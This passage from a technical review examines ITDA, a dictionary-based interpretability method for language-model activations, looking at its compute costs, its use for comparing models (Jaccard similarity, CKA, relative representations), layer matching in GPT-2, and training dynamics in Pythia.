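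Sparse autoencoders may also need fewer training tokens than usual for some purposes. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, chanind-goodfire varied the budget from 114 million to 909 million tokens and the dictionary from 32,768 to 524,288 atoms. Scores for detecting concepts stayed between 0.775 and 0.792, a difference too small for the test to detect reliably. At least on that test, an autoencoder trained on the smallest budget would be a baseline for ITDA that takes less computation to train.

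The computation adds up quickly when a project needs many autoencoders. He et al. used 14 GPUs for their Qwen3 collection and call training such collections "highly resource-intensive". For the smallest model, which has 28 layers, they covered three points in each layer, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, which makes 336 autoencoders if they trained every combination. Leask et al. recommend ITDA for projects that would otherwise need many autoencoders, such as studying many checkpoints from a model's training, and for very large models. They don't suggest replacing good autoencoders that already exist.

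### Does searching for every input scale?

The main argument against methods like ITDA is that running a separate search for each input is too slow for modern models. Barez and colleagues describe fast inference as the main advantage of autoencoders over classical dictionary learning. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a learned encoder is most attractive when the dataset is large and the dictionary has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions, as is usual in interpretability.

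Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, call classical dictionary learning "often prohibitively expensive" for language model activations. They compress the keys and values that a model's attention blocks store for every earlier token, using one dictionary of 32,768 atoms for keys and another for values in each layer. They learn the atoms by gradient descent but compute the codes with 16 steps of matching pursuit, modified so that it cannot pick an atom twice. They leave out OMP's refit because solving repeated least-squares problems takes a lot of computation, and they report comparable accuracy without it.

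They argue that even this simpler search is a poor fit for ordinary hardware, because the processor has to read the whole dictionary from memory repeatedly. They estimated the effect with a mathematical model of a conventional AI chip running Llama 3.1 8B. With 1,000 tokens of context, compression slowed generation slightly, from 184 to 190 milliseconds per token. With 256,000 tokens, it made generation almost three times as fast, because reading the uncompressed vectors would have taken longer than searching the dictionary.

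The argument is weaker for building an ITDA than for classical dictionary learning, because K-SVD may go through the whole dataset many times, while ITDA goes through about a million activations once.

The argument is stronger for decoding, especially if a system has to decode every token, as it would when monitoring a model in use. Storing the products between atoms solves this for a dictionary of 17,939 atoms, but the table grows with the square of the number of atoms and would need about 4.4 TB for a million. Without the table, a 40-step search over a million atoms the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations would take about 97 billion multiplications per token, dozens of times more than running Gemma itself. This is a problem for Leask and colleagues' suggestion that much larger ITDAs could match the reconstructions of trained autoencoders.

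## Can such dictionaries compare two models?

Researchers can use ITDA to compare two models because each atom is labelled with the prompt and token it came from. On one benchmark, it matched layers across separately trained models better than older methods, though its lead was tiny on the smaller model. But the comparison score mostly reflects which inputs each dictionary reconstructed poorly. It doesn't identify which features differ between the models, and it can change even when the models contain the same information.

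### Two models, two coordinate systems

Two networks with the same design and data usually end up with different coordinates for the same information, because their training starts from different random weights. One model's activations could be a rotated copy of the other's, and the two would still behave identically if their later weights compensated for the rotation.

Suppose that in model A the token "rain" has the activation (1, 0), "tax" has (0, 1) and "storm" has (0.6, 0.8). Model B is model A with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so the three activations are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the two activations for "storm" is zero, even though the models differ only by this rotation.

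Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, saw this when they trained the same small autoencoder on handwritten digits several times. The distances between digits were about the same each time, but the coordinates differed. Their solution is to choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe each activation by its cosine similarity to the anchors' activations in the same model:

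r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₙ))

With "rain" and "tax" as anchors, the relative representation of "storm" is (0.6, 0.8) in both models. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a model's activations doesn't change these numbers.

One test of the idea used FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different data, with about 20,000 words and 300 random anchors. The average cosine between the two vectors for the same word rose from about 0.01 with the original vectors to 0.86 with the relative version. In the relative version, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The ten nearest neighbours agreed much less, with an average overlap of 0.34 to 0.39.

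The method assumes that the angles between activations are the same in both models. Adding a constant vector to every activation breaks this assumption. If model C's activations are model A's plus (1, 1), the relative representation of "storm" becomes about (0.93, 0.97). Moschella and colleagues point out that networks often centre their activations, but residual stream activations may need separate centring, as class means do.

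### Comparing dictionaries by their labels

Leask and colleagues build an ITDA for each model from the same text and ignore the vectors. They compare the two sets of labels using the Jaccard similarity, or intersection over union:

S = |D₀ ∩ D₁| / |D₀ ∪ D₁|

If two dictionaries have four atoms each and share three labels, the union has five labels and the score is 3/5. The models need to split text into the same tokens, or someone has to align the tokens first.

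The score does not change under rotation. Matching pursuit uses only dot products, which a rotation preserves, so ITDA selects the same activations in both models. Other changes do affect the score. The four activations from the earlier construction example show this: "rain" (2, 0), "storm" (1.6, 1.2), "tax" (0, 1) and "snow" (2, 1). With L0 = 1 and τ = 0.2, ITDA processes them in this order and keeps "rain", "storm" and "tax". The table compares this dictionary with a second one built after a single change.

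| Change | Second dictionary | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate every activation by 90 degrees | rain, storm, tax | 1 |
| Double the length of every activation | rain, storm, tax, snow | 0.75 |
| Raise τ to 0.7 | rain, storm | 0.67 |
| Read "storm" last | rain, tax, snow | 0.5 |
| Add a new feature to "tax", making it (0, 1, 5) | rain, storm, tax | 1 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the models contain the same information, but the score is below 1. A researcher can use the same reading order and threshold for both models, but their activations may still differ in length, so the activations need rescaling before a shared threshold means the same thing in both.

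The last row shows the opposite problem. The second model represents something new and large at "tax", but the score is still 1 because "tax" was already an atom. The measure shows which inputs ITDA could not reconstruct well, and a model can change what it represents for an input without changing whether ITDA stores it.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes three ways two autoencoder atoms can match: they can point in similar directions, be active on the same inputs, or have similar effects on the model's output. It proves that the first two can vary independently even when both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly. Overlap between ITDA labels tests none of the three. More generally, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) notes that similarity measures do not detect when two models rely on different features of the input, as long as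 their representations or predictions are similar.

Trained autoencoders can also be compared through shared inputs, although their atoms have no labels. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) did this for Pythia and Mamba, a non-transformer language model. For each of 12,288 Mamba atoms, it found the Pythia atom that was active on the most similar set of tokens, measured by Jaccard similarity. The best matches scored between 0.234 and 0.411. The paper had no baseline for judging these scores, but the method does compare what individual atoms respond to.

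### Matching layers

The main test of ITDA's measure comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). The test takes two networks with the same design but different random starts, and matches each layer of the first to the most similar layer of the second, which should be the one at the same depth. The score is the fraction of correct matches.

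Leask and colleagues ran this test on the residual streams of five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. They compared ITDA with four other measures:

- Linear regression measures how well one layer's activations predict the other's.
- SVCCA keeps the directions that hold most of each layer's variance, aligns the two sets with linear maps, and averages the correlations.
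- Linear CKA compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in one layer with the pattern in the other.
- The relative measure follows Moschella and colleagues, with random anchors.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Guessing would score about 0.08 on the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and 0.04 on the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. Five models make 20 ordered pairs, so the result for GPT-2 small is based on about 240 matches, and ITDA's lead over relative representations is two or three matches. On GPT-2 medium, it is about 50 out of 480. The published table has no error bars, and the matches are not independent because they all come from the same five models.

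The ITDA paper is also ambiguous about the relative baseline. One passage describes the method as assigning each activation to its nearest anchor, which would discard most of the similarities that Moschella and colleagues use. If the experiment did this, their full method might have scored higher.

The GPT-2 results differ a lot from those of Kornblith and colleagues. On their ten small image networks, linear CKA matched 99.3% of layers and linear regression matched 45.4%. On transformers, every measure did better than chance and the differences between measures were small. Matching layers is probably harder in a residual stream, because each layer adds to the stream and neighbouring layers look alike. The test also counts a match that is off by one layer as a complete failure.

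Leask and colleagues present their measure as one that avoids learning a map between the models. CKA avoids this too. If the rows of X and Y are the centred activations of the two models for the same inputs, linear CKA is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Replacing Y with a rotated copy of X gives exactly 1. ITDA's practical advantage is that, once someone has built the dictionaries, comparing them requires only two lists of labels instead of two large sets of activations.

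Dictionary size may explain part of ITDA's accuracy at matching layers. Typical activation length can vary between layers, so the same threshold could give a large dictionary at one layer and a small one at another. Two dictionaries of very different sizes cannot have a high Jaccard similarity, so corresponding layers would tend to match because their dictionaries are about the same size. Matching layers by dictionary size alone would show how much size contributes.

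### Telling two architectures apart

Leask and colleagues also merged the dictionaries from all the layers of each model into one set. The Jaccard similarity between these sets was 0.56 to 0.59 for two GPT-2 models of the same size and 0.46 to 0.47 for a small and a medium model. If the sets were equal in size, same-size models would share about 72–74% of their labels, and a small and a medium model about 63–64%.

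The ranges do not overlap, so the score separates the two architectures. But GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers and longer vectors, so its merged set is probably larger, and a difference in set size limits how high the score can be. If one set had 10,000 labels and the other 15,000, the similarity could not exceed 0.67, even if the larger set contained every label in the smaller.

ITDA could also raise all the scores by storing nearly every token at the beginning of its data, as it seems to have done for Llama, judging by the atom numbers. If half of each dictionary came from this phase, any two models run on the same text would score at least 0.33.

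The ITDA paper doesn't report a baseline from untrained models, which would help here. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models using CKA and found an average similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between randomly initialised ones. This suggests that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture rather than from what they learned. The same could be true of the ITDA scores.

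### Following a model through training

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) found in *SVCCA* that the layers of image networks reach their final form in order, starting with those nearest the input. They used this to save computation by freezing the lower layers partway through training.

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) found a similar pattern in the Pythia language models using CKA. Larger models also stabilized sooner. After 20% of training, the similarity between the MLP outputs and their final state was about 0.8 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.5 in the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models.

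Leask and colleagues built hundreds of ITDAs for the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, one for each layer except the last, at every 10,000th training step. They compared each dictionary with the one from the end of training. The first two layers reached a similarity of 1 during the last third of training. No other layer settled before the end, and deeper layers had lower similarity at the second-to-last checkpoint.

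This fits the bottom-up pattern, but the residual stream partly guarantees it. The stream after layer 5 contains the output of layers 1 to 4, so it can hardly stabilize while those layers are still changing. Diehl Martinez and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring the output of each attention and MLP block separately.

A score of exactly 1 is also a strict criterion, because small changes in the activations can push one of them over the threshold, and storing it can change whether ITDA stores later ones. The first two layers may have become very stable, or their thresholds may have been so low that ITDA stored every distinct activation, which would give a score of 1 whether or not the layers had changed. The dictionary sizes would help to distinguish these explanations.

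### Base and fine-tuned models

Leask and colleagues propose using ITDA to find out how fine-tuning changes a model, for example whether chat training makes it more sycophantic. They did not try this, and no one appears to have published such a comparison since.

Methods that use the activations directly have become more common. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the two usually still have similar coordinates, and researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's. ITDA's invariance to rotations is therefore least useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the use its inventors intended.

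*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations over the first few tokens of random text. The average often reveals what the training was for, even when the text is unrelated to it. A language model acting as an investigator can read the difference as a list of words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to produce text like the fine-tuning data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden backdoors, also passes the difference through the base model's J-lens to estimate its effect on the final activations.

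Jacob and Santiago report from a two-week project that autoencoders trained on the difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version helped them understand what had changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a system trained to describe single activations in words can also describe the difference between two models.

ITDA could miss the kind of change that is easiest to find by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the stored atoms contain that vector too, so ITDA might keep mostly the same labels as before.

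One could test ITDA on a model fine-tuned for a known purpose, such as giving medical advice. If the atoms found only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary came mostly from medical text, the labels would be useful for model comparison. Fine-tuning another copy of the original model on ordinary text would show how many labels change without medical training.
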